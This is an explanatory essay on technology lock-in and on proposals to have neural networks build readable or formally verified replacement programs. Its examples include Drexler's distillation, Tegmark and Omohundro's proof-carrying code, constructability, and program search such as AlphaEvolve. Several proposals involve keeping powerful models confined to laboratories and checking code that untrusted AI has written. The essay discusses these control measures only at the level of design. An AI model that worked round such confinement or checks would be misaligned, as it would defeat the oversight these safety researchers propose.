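# Could advanced AI undo its own paradigm lock-in by building alternatives to neural networks?

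## What is paradigm lock-in, and how could AI undo its own?

A paradigm in artificial intelligence is a general way of building AI systems and the methods, hardware and skills that go with it. The current paradigm is deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Paradigm lock-in occurs when a paradigm stays dominant because each user would lose more by leaving it than by staying, even if another paradigm would work better.

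Neural networks often work very well, but nobody can read them the way an engineer reads a program or prove how they will behave. Companies have bought chips, written software and hired staff specifically for deep learning. Some researchers expect AI to undo this lock-in, because a capable enough neural network could write readable or provably correct software to replace neural networks. Others doubt that anyone in a competitive industry would stop to make the switch.

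### Neural networks, and why nobody can read them

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. With inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 2 and −1, a unit computes 6 − 5 and passes on 1. Engineers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which direction to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves each weight slightly that way. It repeats this with one example after another for a very long time.

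A transformer is a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position take in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the text. Ordinary units then process each position separately. A language model is a network whose basic training task is to predict the next token of a text. Running it repeatedly produces whole passages, and further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions or write and run code.

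A neural network is hard to read in the sense that its weights lack the names, comments, and separate parts with separate jobs that make source code legible. Anyone who has the weights can print them all and, given enough time, redo every multiplication by hand, but no programmer decided what any particular weight is for. A single unit commonly takes part in many unrelated computations, each spread over many units. So engineers learn what a network does mainly by running it, and their tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Researchers have traced some of the mechanisms inside these networks, but they are far from explaining a whole large model.

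### How early adopters tip a market

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when every buyer is rational and well informed. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, as long as everyone else uses it too. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers choose it.

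The road is an example of increasing returns: each adoption makes the option more attractive to the next adopter. Many technologies work this way because experience from using them leads to better versions. In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each adopts whichever technology offers them the higher return when they choose, and keeps it.

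The following example uses invented numbers to show how it works. The number of people who have already chosen A is nA, and the number who have chosen B is nB.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R | 10 + nA | 7.5 + nB |
| Type S | 7.5 + nA | 10 + nB |

Suppose an R arrives first and chooses A, which now leads by one. If an S comes next, A offers 8.5 and B offers 10, so the S takes B and the two are tied again. For a while the lead drifts up and down like a running count of coin tosses. But if A ever gets three ahead, it offers the next S half a point more than B does, so the S takes A against its own preference. From then on every adopter chooses A, so its lead can only grow and the market is locked in. The same happens in reverse if B gets three ahead.

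Before anyone adopts, A and B have equal chances. If the first adopter is an R, A's chance of winning the market rises to two in three, and if the second is also an R, it rises to five in six. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average, but a quarter of the time it happens after only three.

Escaping lock-in gets harder as A's lead grows. When the lead is three, a subsidy of one point on B would lead the next S to choose B again. When the lead is 100, an S gets 97.5 points more from A than from B, and an R gets 102.5 more. A small subsidy then has no effect, and one large enough to work would drive A out instead. Arthur compares a policy of trying to keep both in use to balancing on a razor's edge.

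In this example neither technology is better, so lock-in does little harm. It does more harm when the two improve at different rates. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), includes an example in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and is worth more than A once more than about thirty people have adopted it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and so no one adopts B.

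The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that adopters cannot wait and do not try to guess what others will do later, and that nobody owns or can promote either technology. If the gains from experience eventually level off, the two technologies may end up sharing the market, as neural networks and ordinary programs might. Arthur thought that in practice, most often, people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and their machinery have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This seems closer to the worry about AI. Deep learning won because it worked. The condition that may change is how much harm a system can do if nobody can check it.

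### The quarrel over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production, finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. QWERTY had no commanding lead at the start of the 1880s, when there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines without typebars did not need this layout. Some of these rivals put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

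David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington keyboards. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout (he calls this technical interrelatedness). Each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the system cheaper for the next user, an economy of scale. And retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. The balance may well be different in AI, since chips and software could prove harder to change than people's habits, but it still matters which part is expensive to convert.

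David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard supposedly paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed this and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. A popular version of their case, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), examines the Navy study in detail. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Eighteen others, retrained on QWERTY, started at 29 and improved by only 28 percent. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. The averaging at the start alone cut the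 QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

Later findings are mixed. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets in 2009 and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. But Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and electronic word searches to test stories about the origins of QWERTY, and found strong support for David's arguments. David himself had warned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way. The keyboard now looks like poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology. Arthur's mechanism does not depend on the keyboard example, but anyone who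 claims a case of harmful lock-in has to show that the alternative was better.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a factory's owner would choose the same power system again. In the second, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known so at the time. In the third, a better outcome is or was feasible and people know or could know about it, but it still does not come about. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure. They call such an error remediable, a standard that *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) credits to the economist Oliver Williamson. The standard is strict because a critic must name a specific remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of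 administering it.

Applied to AI, first-degree path dependence would mean that neural networks are the best way to build these systems and that the specialised chips are a sensible investment. Second-degree dependence would mean that another paradigm would have been safer, but nobody could have known that when they invested in neural networks. Third-degree dependence would mean that the industry has a practicable way out that is worth its full cost, but fails to take it.

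David's reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calls the scheme at best of limited usefulness and argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The second point is fair, and it matters for AI because developers could keep using unsafe systems for reasons unrelated to history. Still, the right question about lock-in to the present paradigm is whether it is remediable, and the answer can change over time. A switch that costs too much while people must invent and build the alternative by hand might become worth making once machines do most of the labour.

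Liebowitz and Margolis give a reason to expect that someone would then make it. A party who knows that B is better, and who owns B through a patent or otherwise, can subsidise early adopters and earn the money back from later ones. Arthur's model excludes this by assumption, but it is very common in real markets. It probably works less well for safety, because if a readable AI system lowers the chance of a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people who neither buy nor sell the system, and its owner cannot charge them for it.

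### Does everything possible get built in the end?

There is a much more general argument that lock-in cannot last. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, research priorities change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected one still arrives eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The hope that AI will write its own successors is a version of this last idea, with AI supplying the general progress.

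Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might continue doing research but never develop a technology that they could have developed and that an important capability depends on. Lock-in could make the conjecture false in the second way. Laboratories could work intensely on improving neural networks for a century without putting even a tiny effort into anything else.

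The condition could also fail if a catastrophe ended research before the alternatives arrived. Moreover, the conjecture is about capabilities, whereas a paradigm is a means of getting them. If neural networks can eventually do every task, the conjecture is satisfied even if no readable replacement is ever built. It supports the hope for alternatives only if "powerful AI that people can check" counts as an important basic capability in its own right. That seems a reasonable reading, but it adds to what Bostrom wrote. He also sets no date and says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

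### The argument in five premises

So the claim that AI could undo its own lock-in needs a more specific basis. Here, "the builder" means the neural system that constructs the alternative, and "the replacement" means the readable, verified or transparent system meant to take over the work. The argument has five premises.

1. AI can create an alternative. The builder can produce a replacement that people could not produce by themselves, or could not afford to.
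2. The alternative does the work well enough. It need not equal the builder at everything, but it must do the job for which someone would otherwise use a neural network, at a bearable cost.
3. People can trust it. The builder is itself unreadable and may be mistaken or worse, and a program whose every line is clear may still be too long for anyone to check.
4. Someone has reason to adopt it. Whoever pays the switching cost, which includes the time lost, must gain enough from the change, unless somebody else pays or compels them.
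5. There is time. The replacement must be ready and in wide use before the systems it replaces do the damage that made people want to replace them.

The argument needs all five premises. Even an excellent replacement leaves the paradigm in place if no company adopts it or if it arrives too late. Even if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. The premises are surely not independent, though. A more capable builder makes the first two more likely, but it may also bring the danger closer and so weaken the fifth. Bostrom's conjecture, if true, mostly supports the first.

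Showing that AI could replace some neural networks falls well short of showing that it could replace the paradigm. A bank might ask a language model to write an ordinary program for flagging suspicious payments, then check the program and retire the neural network that used to do the job. This would make the bank safer, but it would still need the language model to revise the program, and laboratories would go on training larger language models. In Arthur's model, technologies can share a market in this way when the gains from experience level off. The paradigm would be replaced only if the most capable general systems, including those that build the alternatives, were no longer neural networks.

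## Who has proposed using neural networks to build their replacement?

Since 2015, several researchers have described ways to use an opaque AI system to make a safer one. They disagree about whether the new system should inherit the old one's ability to learn, the knowledge it gained in training, or only its skill at a particular job. They also disagree about what people would have to check. In almost all the proposals, a neural network still builds the new system in the laboratory, even if it is no longer used outside.

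### Keeping the ability to learn and discarding the knowledge

The earliest of these proposals is Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler assumes that AI systems can already improve other AI systems, that nobody understands what is inside them, that commercial pressure guarantees their use, and that the problem of controlling them has not been fully solved.

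MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild a system. Drexler writes the procedure as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI so that it scores better on the metric. Developers would normally choose a metric that rewards intelligence. Drexler would instead reward smallness, provided the new AI can still pass a wide range of tests after suitable teaching. If the opaque system serves as both base and object, the result is the most compact general learner it can build.

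A compact learner should contain very little knowledge. The process would drop vocabulary because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. No learner can guess a Chinese dictionary from general principles. Plans for acting in the world would also tend to disappear, because they depend on particular facts. People would then teach different subjects to separate copies of the learner and keep track of everything they taught. Resetting a copy after each task would stop it from accumulating knowledge from its work. People would then connect these specialized copies. In Drexler's engineering example, one specialist talks to the users while others generate designs, simulate them and score them.

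In this scheme, people check what goes into a system and don't need to understand how it works. Drexler writes, "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." This makes the plan less demanding than the later ones, but the specialists may be just as opaque as the system that made them. The plan could therefore make AI less dangerous without ending the neural network paradigm. Drexler also concedes that people could combine safe specialists into an unsafe whole, and that it can be very hard to judge what a system might infer from its lessons.

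### Getting the knowledge out

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, saw a neural network's knowledge as the part worth having. Hubinger (2019) described Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, but warned that the account was an interpretation. One of the ideas it describes is microscope AI, in which developers train a network to predict a large body of data but do not let it act. Researchers then look inside the network to find out what it has learned about the world, and people use that knowledge to decide what to do. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would show linguists what the network has learned about language instead of translating sentences.

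Olah also hoped for what he called deliberate design. Researchers mostly try many techniques and keep whatever scores well. With much better interpretability tools, they could find out why a model works and use that to design the next one. He compared the present situation to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has never seen an engineer analyse a bridge may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. The result of deliberate design could still be a neural network, but its designers would understand it. Because people would do the building, this way out of the present paradigm relies on AI much less than the others do.

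Both ideas need a way to read networks. Olah imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because stronger models seemed to have clearer concepts. After that, he expected them to become harder to read as their concepts became alien. He agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves. Hubinger thought a coalition with a long lead might still get by with microscopes for some time.

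Seven years later, developers are still building increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. *AI and World Models* (2026) is much more pessimistic, arguing that even a superintelligence could not overcome the problem by analysing how a network works. That seems too strong, since researchers have already explained some mechanisms inside networks. But if it is right, extracting a program from a network is impossible, though writing a new one from scratch may still be possible.

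Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, add mathematical proof. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. Their procedure divides the work as follows:

1. A neural network discovers algorithms and knowledge through ordinary training.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which states exactly what the new program must do.
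3. An AI writes the program.
4. An AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification.

The result is proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. The program comes with a proof, which the receiving computer checks before running the program. It does this with a small program called a proof checker, which the AI is not allowed to write. Tegmark and Omohundro want the most powerful hardware to eventually refuse any code without a suitable proof. People would have to get the specification, the checker and the hardware right, but wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the code.

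They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose insides look too messy to verify easily. They also expect no loss of performance. Neural networks learn well because training can improve their weights in many small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. After training, this advantage no longer matters, and conventional software could run the same algorithm efficiently: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." This argument is persuasive if the network has learned something like a sorting method, but less so if it has learned millions of loosely related facts, because the software would have to contain those as well.

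There are two ways to get the program in step 3. A language model could write out what it has learned to do as a program, much as physicists turn their sense of how objects fall into equations. But humans are the only species that does this well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to do it, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a separate AI could examine the network's weights and work out the algorithm. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a modest version of this, which builds explicit substitutes for blocks of a transformer and attaches certificates that a simple program can check. Each certificate records how closely the substitute matches the original block on a particular set of data, which is much weaker than a proof about every possible input.

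### Asking a language model to write the program

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (Skalse, 2023) starts from the fact that some answers are easier to check than to find. People can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because they can check each step. But to trust a chess move, anyone who isn't good at chess has to trust the player.

Joar Skalse proposes asking a neural network to write a readable chess-playing program instead of asking it for moves. People check the program, which then chooses the moves. The program's inner workings do not have to resemble the network's at all.

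His more practical example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and test it thoroughly, but they cannot try every question a patient might ask. Skalse would have the model write an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions by explicit rules, to give the advice in its place. Reviewers might then be able to establish that no input leads the program to recommend homeopathy. Skalse was fairly sure that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, could already write a decent system of this kind with some direction.

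### Is readable AI harder to build than opaque AI?

A commenter called Beren raised two objections to Skalse's plan. The first was that an AI that could write a readable general intelligence would probably have to be a general intelligence itself, especially since its training data would contain no examples of a readable one. The second was that a readable general intelligence could be fundamentally harder to build than an opaque one, because intelligence is messy, detailed and full of rules of thumb. Beren argued that every known example of intelligence, whether a brain or a neural network, is a large mass of optimised computation, and that none is an expert system.

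Skalse accepted the first point but did not think it mattered, because he wanted AI that people can trust and was not trying to avoid building powerful AI. He thought the second was probably true, though he wasn't sure to what extent. He added that if intelligence cannot be made readable, ambitious attempts to interpret neural networks must fail too, because a complete explanation of a network would amount to a readable program. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather rely on interpretability, but it gives no reason to think that either approach will work.

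Skalse's better reply is that the main trouble with expert systems is how long they take to write, and a fleet of language models might do 1,000 years of programming over a weekend. For example, IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took a large team four years, whereas Skalse thought someone could probably match it in an afternoon by giving GPT-2, an early language model, some extra training.

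Another commenter doubted that more labour would be enough, because difficult tasks have many unusual cases, and a huge set of special rules might handle them worse than a small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. The commenter asked for an example of a task that was hard to program and where an expert system would be more robust than the network. Skalse had no example, but replied that people could accept some loss of performance in return for transparency, and that the program didn't have to be an expert system.

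This discussion also produced a compromise. For chess, language models could write 1,000 short Python functions, each detecting one feature of a position, such as whether White still has both bishops. A neural network would use these features to evaluate positions, and a conventional search would choose the move. The network could be smaller because the functions would handle some of the computation, so there would be less to interpret.

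The commenter who suggested this also defended the approach by arguing that it can't be harder to produce and explain some program that does the job about as well as a given network than to explain the network itself, because anyone who explains the network has solved both problems. The argument is correct, but both problems might still be too hard. Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some opaque parts, at least in some fields. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar method without the network, in which language models write the features as code and decision trees, which are branching series of simple tests, make the predictions.

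### Building AI by pull request

In *Constructability* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, who worked at the French AI safety organisation Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, turn the idea into a routine for software development. The process starts with a simple, plainly coded AI, and a language model proposes a change that adds an ability or corrects a mistake. Automatic tests and other language models examine the change, people audit the code, and the process repeats. Unlike ordinary training, this leaves a record of when each change entered the program and why.

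The builder would be a neural network about as good at programming as a very good human. Developers would confine it to a laboratory and release only the code that passed the audit. They would remove dangerous skills before release, and the released system would not keep learning. Segerie and Gédéon ask for readable code rather than proofs because they expect readable code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce. Their plan also needs an international agreement to keep all powerful AI systems inside laboratories, and they admit such an agreement looks very unstable.

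Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that did not use deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 points, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But no one has written a comparably strong program for Go or image recognition without deep learning. Segerie and Gédéon suggest that this may be because people program slowly. They estimate that Watson took about 100 person-years to build, and cite a forecast that by 2030 the copies of a single model could do 1.8 million years of work. They acknowledge that the whole plan depends on whether high performance requires something like a neural network, however much labour is available.

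They built a small prototype to recognise one class of photographs, mostly of daisies. They described the flower as a stem, a leaf and a head made up of petals and a disk. Then they cut photographs into segments, trained tiny neural networks to recognise the different parts, and combined the results. The complete system was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary small network. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because half the test images showed the flower.

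Some of the results were still encouraging. In this very small system, the researchers could inspect the parts and see that, on one image, the petal detector worked and the disk detector did not. They could also replace the petal detector with one they had trained separately, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But the parts were all neural networks, and the researchers had to sort the image segments by hand because language models were too unreliable at it. The experiment did not test the central claim that an AI can write the recogniser in plain code.

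They planned to extend the method to five randomly chosen classes, convert most of the small networks into code, and try to build a language model from understandable parts. The project raised no money, according to Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*. One person who offered to contribute still expected it to fail. This supporter thought fully plain-coded systems were impractical for the most concerning kinds of AI, and saw more promise in splitting one big model into several smaller ones.

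The two researchers see three paths in the long run. The most modest leads to many narrow systems, such as a household robot that can load the dishwasher but cannot kill anyone. They consider this path very feasible and very safe, although unstable in the very long run. Another path, "guided meditation", gradually takes apart an existing model such as GPT-5 with a lot of human guidance. They rate it as very hard but fairly safe. If the resulting methods also needed less data than deep learning, they could replace it.

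On the "liberation" path, a neural network writes a plain-code version of a leading model. The researchers suggest that there may be a "liberation speed", a generation n at which GPT-n could directly write a GPT-p in plain code, where p is greater than n. If generation 7 could write only a plain program as good as generation 5, developers would still have to train a network to reach generation 8. But if generation 7 could write generation 8 as a plain program, that program should be able to write its own successor, and nobody would need deep learning any more, even to write the programs. Nobody knows whether such a generation exists. The researchers call this path feasible but unsafe because it would produce a powerful general AI. They caution elsewhere that even a transparent one is too dangerous to run autonomously.

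### Keeping the strongest networks in the laboratory

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark (2025) proposes that people should not deploy their most powerful future neural networks. Instead, people would use the networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then have them export the results as formally verified software. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to steer a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer.

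This is a more confident version of the 2023 plan. Tegmark and Omohundro worried then that a network might be able to put its own knowledge into code only once it was already dangerously intelligent. Tegmark now presents the same connection between intelligence and this ability as a reason for hope, and conjectures that smarter networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they know. Both could be true, in which case the method might work best when the network using it is most dangerous.

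*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verified programs of this kind in its research agenda, but describes them as partly a form of capability reduction. An AI might be able to write verified code for only some of what it knows, just as a physicist can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the image processing by which people recognise their mothers. The program would lack the AI's other abilities, which could be useful for safety, but people would have to give up some tasks or leave them to neural networks.

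Most proposals from 2026 have narrower aims. Ahrendt (2026), in *Let's Talk AI with Computer Science Expert Wolfgang Ahrendt*, wants AI to help write programs that people can trust even if they do not trust the AI, which is close to Skalse's idea but concerns software in general. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) recommends making the model's own computations readable, so that people can audit the system and intervene while it is in use. Its neuro-symbolic models still contain neural networks, combined with explicit symbols. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes a network from a specification, so the replacement is itself a neural network.

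The table compares the main proposals as procedures.

| Proposal | What goes in | What the builder does | What people check | What they finally use | Does a neural network stay in use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler | An opaque, self-improving AI | Makes the smallest general learner it can | Test results and teaching material | Linked specialists | Possibly; the specialists may be opaque |
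| Microscope AI, as described by Hubinger | A network trained to predict data | Learns; people or tools then read it | What the network has learned | Knowledge that guides decisions | Yes, as an instrument |
| Deliberate design, also from Hubinger | Existing models and better interpretability tools | Nothing; people design the next model | Why the model works | A model its designers understand | Probably |
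| Tegmark and Omohundro | A trained network and a specification | Writes code and a proof | The specification; a proof checker does the rest | Proof-carrying code | For discovery, but generally not in deployed code |
| Skalse | A language model and a task | Writes a readable program | The program | The program, perhaps with some opaque parts | As the builder, and perhaps in those parts |
| Segerie and Gédéon | A simple program and a confined language model | Proposes changes one at a time | Each change and the finished code | Narrow, plainly coded systems | As the builder, and at first in small parts |
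| Tegmark | The most powerful networks and a specification | Exports knowledge as code with a proof | The specification; a proof checker does the rest | Verified software | Only in the laboratory |

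## Can language models write programs that do a neural network's job?

In 2023, Skalse had no example of a readable program that would beat a neural network at a task that is hard to program. Since then, language models have written programs that beat neural networks at many games and simulated control tasks. Most of these programs come from program search, in which a language model writes and revises a program many times and a computer scores each version. The finished program usually runs without the language model.

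### How program search works

To start a program search, a person supplies a description of the task, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. The rest is a loop:

```
pool = [(starting program, its score)]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = a few high-scoring programs from the pool
    child   = the language model's attempt to improve on them
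    score   = the result of running the child on the task
    if the child ran without crashing:
        add (child, score) to the pool

return the highest-scoring program in the pool
```

The loop changes the pool of programs but not the language model's weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

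The prompt can be simple. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) show the model two of the best programs so far and ask for a better one. The model may combine them, change one or write something new. The researchers also keep several separate pools of programs, called islands, so that one mediocre idea is less likely to take over the search.

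*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives two reasons why having a language model repeatedly improve a program works better than asking it for a finished one. Language models rarely get a complex algorithm right in one attempt, but they are much more reliable at improving code that already works. Running each program also produces a real result, so the search doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own code.

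### Learning to play Breakout without a neural network

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, wanted to test game software without the computation needed to run a neural network every time, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a Python program that plays Breakout. Codex, using GPT-5.4, kept revising one program instead of drawing on a pool of programs, and it worked from logs and video recordings as well as the score.

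Codex began by working out which of the 128 bytes of the game's memory held the positions of the ball and the paddle. Its first program predicted where the ball would come down and moved the paddle there, which scored 99 points. Removing an aiming adjustment raised the score to 387, but then the ball settled into a loop where the paddle always returned it without it hitting another brick. After three more changes, the program solved the game.

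| Score | What was going wrong | What Codex changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 387 to 507 | The ball was going round in a loop | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side |
| 507 to 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such a ball |
| 839 to 864 | Late in the game, the sideways aim pulled the paddle out of position | Reduce the sideways aim as the ball gets close, and correct for a short delay in the paddle's movement |

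The final program reached the maximum possible score of 864 in all three test games. Codex later replaced the part that read the game's memory with one that found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen, and this version also reached 864. Anyone who knows Python can follow these changes.

Breakout suits the method because simple geometry describes most of the game. Weng also ran Codex on 57 Atari games without human help, six times per game. Weng compared the resulting programs with PPO, a common way to train a neural network by trial and error, scoring both relative to a human player. The programs had a median score of 0.83, counting the better of two kinds of input for each game, while two versions of PPO had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. Overall this is roughly a draw, but there were large differences on individual games, and PPO was much stronger on some, such as Atlantis and Road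 Runner.

In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration and planning, Codex's best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves. It hardly responded to what was happening in the game. The experiment left out the random action repeats that researchers often add to stop memorised routes from working.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google's FunSearch, published in 2024, applied program search to mathematical constructions and to rules for packing items into bins. It worked on small scoring functions (*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, 2026). Two other systems from the same period applied language models to games and robots. Voyager played Minecraft and built a library of code for the skills it learned, but it needed the language model to keep writing new skills. Eureka used a language model to write reward functions, which tell a learning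 system how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then produced the controller (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Eureka's code therefore helped train a neural network rather than replace one.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can work on entire codebases and write programs hundreds of lines long, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Its best-known practical result is a rule that engineers can read and debug, used in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a machine-learning model that engineers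 compiled directly into Borg's scheduler, so a company can evidently adopt a readable rule for one decision and use machine learning for another.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many later uses. In two days the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's cache, a job that had taken people months. It also improved a logistics company's routes by 10.4 percent. But program search can strengthen the present paradigm as well as replace parts of it, and several of the successes improved neural networks. AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of one of the largest transformers at Klarna, a payment company. It also increased how often a network for managing power grids found workable solutions, from 14 percent to over 88 percent.

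The method is also now widely available. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The circle-packing project broke ten records for $28, using a single Python script that called a language model once per round.

It is harder to say how much of this is invention. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 searches by four systems on 16 mathematical and programming problems. The most common edit adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's design or made it more efficient were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

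These findings weaken claims that program search discovers new ideas, but they matter less for replacing neural networks, because a well-tuned version of an old method is enough if it works. It may also be easier to read, and the mathematical programs in the study typically grew by only about a third.

### Programs that compete with learned systems

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. It decides where to look first by using a heuristic, a rule that estimates how far each position is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a very short form of program search. For each type of problem, they asked a language model for 25 heuristics, tested them on practice problems and kept the best one without revising any of them.

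In Blocksworld, one of the eight types, the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The heuristic chosen from those written by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, checks every block that the goal mentions. If a block is out of place, the heuristic adds 1 to its estimate, plus 2 for each block on top, so a misplaced block under two others adds 5. The estimate is often too high, but with this simple rule the planner solved 66 of the 90 test problems, compared with 44 for the best standard heuristic. Corrêa and colleagues chose the rule using practice problems with at most 29 blocks, while the test problems had up to 488.

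Across all eight types, DeepSeek's heuristics solved 373 of 720 problems. The best standard heuristic solved 324, and the best heuristic learned from data, which used statistical methods rather than a neural network, solved 371. DeepSeek's heuristics cost less than a dollar for each type of problem and ran in a slow Python planner made for teaching, while the others ran in optimised C++. In one type, Floortile, DeepSeek's heuristics solved only 4 of 90 problems, while a standard heuristic solved 14.

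This is also a good way to use code from a source people don't fully trust. A bad heuristic can make the planner slow or keep it from finding a plan, but it can't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner considers only legal actions.

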